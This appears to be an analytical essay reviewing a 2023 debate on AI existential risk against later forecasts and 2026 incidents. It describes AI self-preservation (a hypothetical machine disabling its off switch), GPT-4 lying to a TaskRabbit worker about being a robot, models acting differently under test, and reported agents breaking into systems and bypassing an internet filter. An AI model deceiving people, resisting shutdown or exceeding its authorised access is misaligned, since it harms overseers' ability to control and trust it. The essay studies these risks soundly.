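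Forecasters still disagree by decades. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The definition required AI to do better than a very good professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. If it did come by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts were therefore giving very roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, 27 years after the debate.

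Forecasts on Metaculus in July 2026 were much earlier, at 2028 for "weakly general AI" and 2032 for the first general AI system, though the site defines these differently. All of these dates fall within Bengio's range of a few years to a few decades, partly because the range was so wide, but a wide range was probably right. Mitchell's "not in the foreseeable future" has held up less well. Nobody has proved her wrong, but her position is hard to defend when the typical expert thinks there is a substantial chance of superhuman AI within the working life of someone who was a student in 2023.

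### What LeCun and Mitchell could reply

LeCun has an answer to METR's figures. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do well where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's tasks involve software. Progress there is what he would expect to see. The physical world is much less predictable than language, and there, The Korea Times reports, he sees "a huge gap". No robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without any training. No car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. (The teenager has also spent 16 years or so finding out how objects move, but this helps LeCun's case, because it is the sort of knowledge he thinks the machines lack.)

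He had also warned Griffiths in 2023 that growth that looks exponential always levels off eventually. He said he didn't know when it would in this case, and admitted that it had already lasted longer than expected. The eight doublings in METR's figures are good evidence of what has happened since GPT-4, but we can't tell from them whether there will be another eight.

Mitchell has warned against taking a model's fluency at face value. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan held at the university, she described asking ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. The picture had an elephant in it, but ChatGPT assured her that it didn't. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the program that made the image, so it couldn't see the result. Its assurance was worthless, however natural it sounded.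 But engineers can fix this kind of failure by connecting the two programs better, so it is weak evidence of how far off superhuman AI is. The discussion also took place before the 2026 results and doesn't rebut them. Mitchell's argument about bodies is a better reply, since an ordinary kitchen has far more rules to discover than a small game does.

LeCun's examples of robots and cars are good evidence that something is missing, but a machine might still outperform people at intellectual work without being able to drive or clear a table. The Forecasting Research Institute excluded mainly physical jobs from the definition it gave the experts who answered 2050. If LeCun is right, better coding scores won't show whether a machine needs to understand the physical world to outdo people at science, business or persuasion.

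## Would a superhuman AI act against people?

The Pro team had to explain why a superhuman AI might harm people, since its arrival wouldn't by itself mean that it would. Their explanation requires only that the AI have a goal, meaning that it selects its actions by whether they lead to a certain result. It wouldn't need to hate people or be conscious. A car's navigation system has a goal in this sense, although nobody thinks it has desires.

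Tegmark and Bengio spread their argument over several speeches and never set it out in order. They argued that people will struggle to give a machine exactly the goal they have in mind, and that almost any goal gives the machine a reason to keep running and to gain control over its surroundings. In their view, a machine that is capable enough will therefore resist when people try to correct it.

### Goals that leave something out

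On stage, Bengio used the fossil fuel industry to illustrate a badly chosen goal. According to Video Highlight, he said that these companies had hidden the destruction they caused because they were pursuing profit, and that a company's aims can differ from what society needs. Global warming was a side effect, and the pursuit of profit gave the companies no reason to avoid it.

People take most of what they care about for granted, so their instructions to a machine can leave much of it out. A website owner who has a program maximise clicks, for example, may get articles that provoke outrage.

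Training adds another difficulty, because developers don't write down a modern system's goals. They reward results they like, and training makes those results more common. If every article that drew clicks during training was also one that readers valued, a program that had learned to seek clicks would have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to serve readers, so the developers couldn't tell the two apart from their scores.

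The debaters mostly agreed about this part. One said that getting a computer to do what people intend is still an open problem. Another, apparently LeCun, said that people would have to design goals for machines, much as they write laws to align individuals' interests with the common good. They disagreed about how hard designing those goals would be.

### Why almost any goal would do

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any final goal. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect sports cars both need money. The instrumental goals usually proposed for a machine are staying in operation, acquiring resources such as computing power, and preventing anyone from changing its goal.

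Bengio was especially worried about machines with a goal of preserving themselves. In his opening statement he warned that they would be new entities in the world, and that people could end up at their mercy. Von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought the Pro team should have introduced instrumental goals at the start and returned to them whenever the Con team said a superhuman AI would have no reason to do bad things.

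A simple calculation shows why self-preservation could follow from a goal that has nothing to do with it. Imagine a machine whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, and which will prove 1,000 if it runs until the end of the year. Its owners may switch it off tonight, before it has proved any. It could disable the switch, but if they catch it doing so, they will certainly shut it down. Let *p* be the chance that they switch it off if it does nothing, and *q* the chance that they catch it if it interferes:

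expected theorems if it does nothing = (1 − p) × 1,000

expected theorems if it interferes = (1 − q) × 1,000

The machine does better by interfering whenever *q* is smaller than *p*. Suppose the owners have a 5% chance of switching it off, so that doing nothing yields 950 theorems on average. If they would catch it interfering 30% of the time, interfering yields 700, so the machine leaves the switch alone. At 1%, interfering yields 990, so it disables the switch.

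This result doesn't depend on the theorems. The 1,000 is on both sides of the comparison, so the result would be the same whether it stood for cured patients or paperclips. The two cases differ in how easily the machine can get away with resisting its owners. A weak machine and a strong one could have the same goal, and only the strong one would resist. If so, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

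The calculation also assumes that the machine knows the switch exists, plans ahead, and values theorems proved after tonight. Writing below his essay, von Wendt used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's term "strategic awareness" for part of this, a model of the world that includes the AI itself. He stressed that it needs no feelings or inner experience, and thought GPT-4 might already show early signs of it. A program that answers one question and stops would gain almost nothing from disabling its switch.

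The theorem machine also has no goal except proving theorems. If its goal gave enough weight to its owners' wishes, acting against them would no longer be its best option. So the argument is convincing for a machine that pursues a single result without limit, but it doesn't establish that training will produce such a machine.

Disabling a switch doesn't kill anyone, either. To explain how people might die, Tegmark compared superhuman AI to humanity, which has unintentionally wiped out other species when their needs conflicted with its own. In his interview with The Hub, he gave the example of people who chop down a rainforest to make money and, "as a by-product", destroy some of the species living there, though they have nothing against them. The comparison shows well that indifference can be as deadly as malice. It is weaker as a prediction, because people will have a great deal of say in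 what AI systems are trained to do, and the rainforest species had none in what humans would want.

### Mitchell and the dumb superintelligence

Mitchell thought the scenario contradicted itself. In her opening statement, she called it the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, the mistake of imagining a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks common sense. Her example seems to have been a machine asked to fix climate change. She argued that a machine smarter than people would understand the request and the reasons for it, including that people don't want to go extinct. She added that intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions, and that giving unchecked autonomy and resources to a machine without this insight would make no sense.

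Mitchell had made much the same point against Stuart Russell in 2021, as a listener describes in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the Toronto debate, took her to mean that the machines' intelligence would stop them from destroying the planet.

Her reply works against one version of the danger, in which a machine misunderstands an instruction such as "fix climate change". But a machine could understand what people want without being motivated to do it. A successful fraudster uses his knowledge of his victims' hopes and fears to rob them, and understanding them better would not make him honest. Similarly, a program trained to maximise clicks might know that the website's owner wanted readers to see things they valued, but it would use that knowledge only if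 doing so served its goal.

This answer rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Russell's 2021 reply to her relied on the same claim. Von Wendt put it more simply in a reply to a commenter: "Intelligence tells you what to do, not what to want."

According to von Wendt, nobody named the thesis on stage, and one commenter thought the Pro team had missed the chance to tell Mitchell that a superhuman AI would understand our goals but not care about them. This is a little unfair to the team. In Video Highlight's summary, an unnamed speaker, presumably from the Pro team, calls it naive to assume that AI will care about people once it is smart enough. The speaker described intelligence as a tool that can serve good or bad ends and said that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. The summary also includes a garbled comparison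 with mammoths, which was probably meant to show that human intelligence did the mammoths no good.

The Pro team did state the principle, but they seem to have stated it well after Mitchell's opening, and in answer to the claim that intelligence is good in itself. Listeners would have had to connect it to her climate example on their own. Bengio's example of fossil fuel companies would have made the connection easy to see. As another commenter recalled his argument, the oil companies had known about global warming. They understood what people wanted and carried on anyway. But Bengio used the example to argue for regulation.

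The orthogonality thesis proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. A commenter under von Wendt's essay considered it almost certainly true but hardly any evidence of danger, because it means only that an intelligent machine *could* have terrible goals. He is right. The thesis refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to end up with a machine that behaves badly.

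Mitchell could have made a stronger argument from the machine's understanding of people. Suppose developers manage to build a machine that aims to do what its owner wants but is uncertain what that is. It estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 10% chance of losing the owner 50. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it leaves the switch working, and the owner would recognise a bad plan and stop it, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This machine has a reason to accept correction, and it becomes more useful as it understands people better. Russell proposes machines of roughly this kind in *Human Compatible*.

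But developers have to give the machine that goal, and no one knows how to do that reliably through training. They can use the machine's understanding of people to help, but that understanding doesn't give the machine the goal by itself.

### LeCun's orangutans

LeCun objected instead that a machine would not want power. He told The Hub that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and chimpanzees did. Orangutans, he said, "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". Machines wouldn't either, he argued, because people would build them to be subservient. He also thought that even among humans, the smartest people generally aren't the ones who want to be leaders.

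He evidently made this argument on stage too. Video Highlight mentions the baboons and chimpanzees but not the orangutans, and it reverses his point about the first two by suggesting they had no desire to dominate.

LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, so the fact that some clever people become tyrants is not a good reason to fear that a clever machine would. However, the Pro team's argument doesn't depend on a machine wanting to dominate. The theorem machine disables its off switch because it will prove more theorems that way. Similarly, a chess program has no social rank to defend and didn't evolve in a group, but it still takes control of the centre of the board because that helps it win.

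Orangutans are a good example for the other side. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest in Borneo and Sumatra to grow oil palms. The growers wanted the land and had no desire to dominate orangutans, and the orangutans' own lack of ambition didn't protect them.

LeCun's remark about leaders has a similar weakness. Von Wendt replied that although the smartest people may not always be in power, the smartest species on Earth is. People differ fairly little in intelligence, so other things, such as ambition and luck, decide who leads them. The comparison between species is more relevant because the debate was about machines that would be far more intelligent than anyone.

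That leaves LeCun's claim that people will build subservient machines. If they can, the Pro team's argument fails at its first step, because the machines will have the right goals. But this is a claim about engineering, and we can't infer from the temperament of orangutans whether the engineers will succeed.

### Would it be worth the trouble?

Gans sided with Con before and after the debate, though he found all four speakers superficial. He thought they had overlooked better reasons not to worry, and he was willing to assume for the sake of argument that superhuman AI would arrive.

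His first argument was that killing people would be difficult and might not be worth it. Humans would be more of a threat to a machine that attacked them than to one that left them alone. Space has far more resources than Earth, and a patient machine could go and get them. If it didn't yet know what it might need from Earth, it would have reason to leave the planet intact. He pointed out that people still put up with mosquitoes because wiping out a species has drawbacks.

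This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a superhuman AI would attack at once. If the theorem machine started a war, its owners would be more likely to notice and shut it down. But that gives the machine a reason to wait only while it is unsure of winning, and an AI could reach space while also using up things on Earth that people need. Gans also conceded that the machine might control people by other means, and that we probably wouldn't notice. Permanent control of that kind could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so Gans's argument is a stronger reason to doubt that AI would kill people than to reject the debate's resolution.

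He also argued that a machine would face its own version of the alignment problem. Before upgrading itself, it would have to consider whether the improved version would still share its goals or become a competitor. It might stop improving itself, or slow down until it had solved the problem, which would give people time. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would go from human level to unstoppable in a few days. The argument doesn't rule out a machine gaining power in ways that don't change its goals, such as running more copies of itself.

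Finally, Gans asked where all the alien machines were. If superhuman AI often destroyed its makers and then spread through space, some of it should have reached us over billions of years. He admitted that we haven't seen any friendly alien machines either, and this weakens the argument a good deal. The lack of sightings suggests that machines which spread between stars are rare or hard to see, but it is little evidence of how the ones that exist treat their makers.

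### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

A speaker, apparently Mitchell, warned the audience to be careful with claims that AI systems deceive people, because the deception often comes from what humans told the system to do. The best-known such claim in June 2023 concerned GPT-4 and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

OpenAI had briefly described the case in a paper it released with GPT-4. According to the paper, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and lied about why it needed help. Vice reported that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human", though it noted that some details were unclear. ARC Evals, the group now called METR, ran the test and later published a step-by-step record.

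ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* makes GPT-4 look much less independent than the early reports did. The researchers gave it the overall goal of autonomous replication and adaptation, which means acquiring resources, copying itself and handling new obstacles. They told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They then instructed it to hire a human to open an account there. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the results in text.

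Hiring a person was therefore the researchers' idea. GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20, and chose a worker, who opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, the site presented another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed giving it to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced the proposal with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

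GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but the site presented a second CAPTCHA. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip. By the time it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

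The warning given in the debate is correct about most of this story. People gave GPT-4 the goal of copying itself, chose the plan, stepped in when it stalled and operated the browser. But ARC Evals recorded no human hint to lie. The fake name may have encouraged the lie, and the record omits the exact wording of the opening prompt, so we can't be sure how much the researchers' setup led to it. On the published evidence, GPT-4 concluded without human help that the truth would hinder its task.

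The episode gives Bengio and Tegmark a real, though very small, example of an instrumental goal, because GPT-4 deceived the odd-job worker as a means to an end. Nobody had trained it to aim at deceiving such workers, and it didn't need that aim to do so. However, GPT-4 was not acting against the people who gave it its instructions.

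## Can AI be made safe by gradual engineering?

LeCun accepted that people would have to design a machine's goals with care. He expected engineers to do this the way they had made flying safe, by building a little at a time and fixing whatever went wrong. Tegmark objected that this method works only if people survive the failures they are supposed to learn from.

### Jet engines and mice

LeCun told Griffiths that he mainly wanted to convince the audience that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He described much the same procedure for building superhuman AI safely in The Hub's interview and, going by Video Highlight, on stage. Such AI won't emerge by accident, he argued, because somebody has to build it. The builders will start with something about as clever as a mouse and keep it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they can watch it and turn it off. They will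 make it cleverer only once it behaves. If at some stage they can't make it behave, they will stop.

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, LeCun said his opponents pictured AI being developed as if someone had built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests, put a thousand people on board and hoped it wouldn't blow up. He called people who say AI is unsafe naive, because anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. That is a poor answer to Bengio, who knew as much about neural networks as LeCun did.

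The analogy with jets has a lot of merit. Early jets were dangerous, nobody proved in advance that they could be made safe, and flying is now one of the safest ways to travel. The analogy also explains why LeCun wasn't troubled that he couldn't say in 2023 exactly how to control a superhuman machine.

He added that companies have no incentive to build dangerous machines, because nobody would want them. This is true of airliners, whose customers are on board when something goes wrong, but less true when the danger falls on other people. A company might want an AI system that would earn it a fortune and expose everyone else to a small risk of disaster.

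TIME's editors attached a note to his answer, saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made airliners so safe.

### Objective-driven AI

In a position paper, LeCun (2022) also proposed a design for a machine that predicts the results of its actions before it acts. That April, he had presented the idea at an AI and physics institute to which Tegmark belonged, and in Toronto he called it objective-driven AI.

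The slides from that talk, by LeCun (2022), show the main parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts how the state will change if the machine takes a certain action. A cost module gives each predicted state a number for "discomfort", and an actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total. In simple form:

next state = Pred(current state, action)

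cost of a plan = C(state 1) + C(state 2) + … + C(final state)

The machine picks the lowest-cost plan whose predicted states all satisfy its safety constraints. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists two further modules, a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the others for the task. It also describes every module as differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in its plan would change the cost, and can improve the plan step by step without trying every possible one.

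Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine across a ward. It loses 1 point for every second it takes, and it must stay at least a metre from every patient. Its world model predicts that driving straight across will take 20 seconds but bring it within 30 centimetres of someone's feet. Going round by the corridor will take 35 seconds, and waiting for the ward to clear will take 60. The straight route would lose the fewest points but breaks the constraint, so the robot takes the corridor.

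Now suppose the engineers find true distances hard to measure, so they instead require that the robot's camera never show a patient less than a metre away. This allows a fourth plan, driving straight across with the camera pointed at the ceiling. The plan carries a 20-point penalty and satisfies the constraint, so the robot chooses it. Every part of the machine has worked as designed, but the patient is no safer than without the constraint.

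Even the first version protects patients only if the world model is right about them. If it predicts that a patient will stay in bed and she gets up, the robot may hit her on a route that passed every check. LeCun told TIME that such a system "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails". That is true of the results the machine predicts, but the actual results may still break the guardrails. His slides also include a faster mode in which the machine reacts directly to what it perceives, without searching through plans. The engineers would need another way to keep it safe in that mode.

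Some of the costs would be fixed. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* compares these to hunger, pain and fear in animals, and contrasts them with a trainable part that helps with particular tasks, such as building a tool. On stage LeCun apparently suggested hard-wiring empathy as well. But even if engineers fix the rule "reduce people's distress", they still have to connect it to something the machine has learned to recognise as distress. A machine that counts only the distress it sees can lower its costs by looking away, like the robot with its camera.

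LeCun accepted that somebody had to write the guardrails, but told TIME that this was easier than people made out because it resembled lawmaking. The comparison is reasonable, but legislators usually repair a bad law after somebody has exploited it. When tax advisers find a loophole, for example, the government loses some money before parliament closes it. Tax advisers are also not vastly more intelligent than legislators. A reader commenting on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a post about LeCun's online argument with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly wrote that company law developed over a long time and through many bloody failures, and gave the East India Company as an example.

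Griffiths asked LeCun which of his opponents' arguments he took most seriously, and LeCun chose the question of how to design AI for safety. He said he had found a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works", but a few sentences later he said that he had a solution and so wasn't worried. His first description was more accurate, because he had a promising research proposal, which is a good reason to fund the research but not to be sure how it will turn out.

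### The blast radius

Tegmark opened the debate by arguing that fixing a technology's problems as they appear stops working once the technology is powerful enough. He called the harm a technology can do its blast radius, and traced its growth from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. He mentioned a tweet in which LeCun said people would make AI safe by repeatedly refining it. Tegmark thought this might work for weaker technologies, but not for superhuman AI, because one mistake could kill everyone.

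A little arithmetic shows what he was worried about. Suppose engineers run 50 trials of increasingly capable systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of a failure from which humanity can't recover. The chance of getting through them all is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

That is about 60%. If these were test flights with a 1% chance of a crash, the engineers would lose half a plane on average. They could study the wreckage after a crash and build a better plane, but nobody is left to study an unrecoverable failure.

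LeCun could fairly reply that the risk would fall below 1%, because engineers learn from small faults as well as from disasters. If what they learn cuts the risk by a tenth after every trial, the chance of getting through all 50 rises to about 90%. But each system is also more powerful than the one before. If the added danger outpaces what engineers learn, so that the risk instead grows by a twentieth after every trial, the chance falls to about 12%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, since LeCun expected engineers to learn faster than the danger grew and Tegmark expected the opposite.

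In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, a podcast episode about the debate, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected that Tegmark never credibly explained how AI would drive people extinct. They have a point, because we know how a nuclear weapon kills and can estimate its blast radius, whereas Tegmark had to infer the damage superhuman AI could do from how capable it would be. He made the comparison again in a later debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, published by Shapira as *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball Debate*, saying that superhuman AI had a far worse downside than hydrogen bombs.

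The missing mechanism weakens his claim that an AI system could cause an unrecoverable failure, but not his claim about engineering. That claim is that if such a failure is possible, the history of jet engines gives no reason to think we would avoid the first one, because no jet could have killed everyone, however badly it was built.

### How much warning?

The best reply to Tegmark is that machines would become dangerous gradually, and that people would see smaller failures first. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" to come long before any that threatened humanity, and merely grumpy or annoying ones before those. Schneier agrees that people would see new risks coming well in advance. *Munk Debate on AI*, written by a viewer, also defends LeCun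 on this point, arguing that it is not reckless to test AI at each level of intelligence from a mouse's upwards.

One debater, evidently Tegmark, made fun of this approach by imagining the four of them in a boat. Bengio warns of a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubts that it exists, and LeCun is confident they will think of something when they get closer. The joke is good but a little unfair, because a real crew could hear the water and measure the current as it approached, and LeCun planned to keep taking measurements.

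Whether gradual engineering can make AI safe depends a lot on how quickly AI could become dangerous. In an online argument with Yudkowsky, LeCun called a "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once, "utterly impossible". One commenter on the post agreed that the most extreme version was very unlikely, but he put the chance of a takeoff lasting only months at more than 10%. He thought the most important disagreement among experts was about how much warning people would get. A few months might be enough to notice a problem, but would leave little time to redesign a machine, test it again and persuade competitors to do the same.

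Slow progress doesn't solve everything either, because a machine that plans ahead, unlike a jet engine, may behave differently when it is being tested. The theorem-proving machine described earlier left its off switch alone only while its owners were likely to catch it tampering with it. Engineers following LeCun's procedure would have found the machine well behaved and made it smarter. To avoid this, they would need to know why it behaved well, which they can't learn just by watching it.

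Still, the gradual approach is much better than building the most powerful machine first, because developers have a chance to study the faults of a system that is not capable enough to hide them. Tegmark's objection shows that LeCun's method could miss the most dangerous failures, but it doesn't count against starting with weaker systems.

### Drugs, tobacco and oil

None of the four debaters opposed regulation. The Con team, LeCun and Mitchell, thought the risk was small enough for development to continue under appropriate rules. They pointed to existing rules for automated driving systems and said that, in any case, developers test AI before releasing it. Mitchell told The Hub she was very optimistic about governments' efforts, but noted that some of the companies calling for regulation were also lobbying against it.

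The debaters disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Tegmark wanted the makers of powerful AI to prove it safe before selling it, as drug companies must. He pointed out that the tobacco industry had also assured people its products were safe, and told Griffiths that companies will always say "trust us". Bengio cited oil companies as a reason for governments to step in.

The tobacco and oil companies are good evidence that a firm may know about a danger and carry on. People knew for decades that cigarettes were dangerous and kept selling them. This counts directly against LeCun's claim to Griffiths that if we realise a technology isn't benefiting humanity, "we just stop".

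The comparison with medicine is more awkward for Tegmark than he realised, because drug regulation itself developed through trial and repair. He told Griffiths that American policymakers created the Food and Drug Administration after companies in the 1950s had asked the public to trust them and then killed a lot of people. He had the dates wrong, since the agency is older than that and Congress began requiring proof of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. But he was right that the strict rules came only after people had died. If Tegmark is also right about how much damage AI could do, governments will have to write the rules before the kind of disaster that would normally persuade them to.

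Another difference is that a drug is mostly harmless until somebody takes it, so a regulator can protect the public by controlling sales. An AI system with access to computers can do damage while its makers are still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would not have prevented that, and a sandbox like the one in LeCun's procedure didn't prevent it either.

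### Would companies just stop?

LeCun's fallback argument was that people would not build AI they couldn't make safe. In the argument with Yudkowsky he went further, saying the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a way to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them".

Besides nuclear-powered cars, he gave Griffiths the example of Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs set off behind it. (He seems to have mentioned nuclear vehicles in his closing statement too, but Video Highlight has "nuclear-powered AI" instead.) The project ended in the 1960s, soon after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. People did abandon a dangerous technology in this case, but an international agreement helped them do it, and Tegmark would have welcomed one for AI.

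Navies did build nuclear-powered submarines. A submarine that can stay under water for months has a large advantage over one that can't, and no navy wanted only its rivals to have that advantage. AI companies are in a position more like that of the navies than that of families, who didn't need nuclear cars to keep up with their neighbours.

The events of 2026 are the best test so far of whether AI developers would stop. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

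Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended that training run and paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In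 tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

LeCun deserves some credit. Companies with billions of dollars at stake stopped several times, and one gave up a release because a model misbehaved. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that commercial pressure would prevent this was wrong.

But he had said people wouldn't build unsafe systems, and these companies stopped only after building them. The two earlier pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself while its competitors kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Semafor had reported that February, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer do so without a significant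 lead over its rivals, which left no promise to pause in a close race, when stopping would be hardest.

The systems involved were also language models, the kind LeCun had called intrinsically unsafe and expected people to abandon. Companies have responded by adding safeguards and training new models. LeCun could answer that these models are still short of human-level intelligence, so it isn't yet time to abandon them.

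All of these incidents were survivable. They are good evidence that companies will respond to a failure they can see, which is half of what LeCun's method requires. But pauses after an incident, however many there are, can't show whether anyone would stop before a failure that nobody could recover from.

### What became of the two researchers' plans

LeCun is still working on his design at AMI Labs, and Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* lists him as the company's executive chairman. In a discussion reported by The Decoder, the other speaker warned of AI agents working against their makers, while LeCun again expressed trust in objective-driven design. He said that a system able to predict whether an action will help or hinder its goal has something equivalent to emotion. He also expected machines to have a form of morality one day, which would depend on how people defined the machines'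 goals and guardrails. The hospital robot's engineers made their mistake in defining these. Nobody has yet built a human-level machine of this kind, so nobody knows whether its guardrails would work.

Bengio turned most of his research towards safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. He and his colleagues had described the idea that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Like LeCun's machine, a Scientist AI would have a model of the world and predict what will happen, but unlike his, it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It would generate several theories to explain what it had observed, estimate how likely each one was, and use them all to answer questions.

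One of the Scientist AI's jobs would be to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent is about to install a program on a hospital's computers, and the limit for acceptable risk is 1%. The Scientist AI assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the program is harmless, and 10% to the theory that it has a 30% chance of shutting down equipment that patients need. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, so the Scientist AI blocks the installation. A machine that relied only on its most likely theory would have allowed it.

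Bengio's approach improves on the robot that acted as if its patient would certainly stay in bed, but it still requires somebody to define harm in a way the system can't misread and to choose the limit. It also has to work quickly and cheaply enough that companies will use it, because a company whose agent waits for permission may lose business to one whose agent doesn't.

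## Could people destroy themselves with AI, or lose control to it gradually?

A machine that always obeyed could still be dangerous. Tegmark told Griffiths that some people would order it to kill as many others as possible, and that the problem would then be "the human being unaligned". He also feared that people would hand over one decision after another to obedient machines, because anyone who refused would fall behind.

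### One person in ten million

Bengio's case about malicious use depends on how many people can get hold of the technology. He had told The Hub that he thought somebody was almost certain to misuse a very powerful system that was easy to obtain. Two days after the debate, he added in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that it makes little difference if most people are decent, since a few violent or misguided ones are enough. He mentioned ChaosGPT, a joke program from that spring that someone had told to destroy humanity, though it was far too weak to try.

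He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which require nuclear material and special equipment that are hard to get. Anyone can download software, and ChatGPT had shown that people could give a computer instructions in ordinary language without knowing how to program.

Suppose that *N* people can use a dangerous system and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

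1 − (1 − p)^N

ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users. If 100 million people used a far more powerful system, and each independently had a one-in-10-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.995%. If only 100,000 people had access, it would be about 1%.

The formula assumes that the users' chances are independent, so that we learn nothing about one person's chances from another's failure. This is doubtful because they would all face the same defences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the defences would stop every attempt, and a 10% chance that they are so weak that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The average user's chance is still one in 10 million, but the chance of a catastrophe is now about 10%, not 99.995%. Bengio was surely right that somebody would try, but the large number of users is much weaker evidence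 that somebody would succeed.

His post gives a formula that combines the chances of four events: that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI (A), that someone would deliberately give it a catastrophic aim (B), that someone would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences would protect us (D).

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

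Bengio left readers to supply the probabilities. If A is 30%, B and C are 50% each, and D is 90%, the risk is 2.25%. Making deliberate misuse certain raises it only to 3%, while raising D to 99% cuts it to about 0.2%. So even a reader who accepts that misuse is very likely has to decide how good the defences are, which is the question LeCun wanted to discuss.

### Would the defenders have the better AI?

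LeCun told Griffiths that the worry about bad actors was legitimate but had existed since an early human first used a bone as a weapon. He said people had always found countermeasures, and that the good people would have the more powerful AI because they were "considerably more numerous and well-funded".

LeCun's example was content moderation. Social networks use AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda, hate speech and violent material, and he said AI was the solution here, not the problem. According to Video Highlight, a Con speaker, presumably LeCun, said the share of harmful content removed automatically had grown a great deal. The speaker also pointed out that the conspiracy movement QAnon had done its damage without AI.

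LeCun's employer, Meta, knew content moderation well, but moderation is unusually favourable to defenders. Every post passes through a system the company owns. If the software misses a harmful post, moderators can remove it the next day and use it to improve the software, and a company that catches 99 harmful posts out of 100 is doing well. A 99% success rate would be much less comforting against people trying to start a pandemic. If 100 groups tried, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

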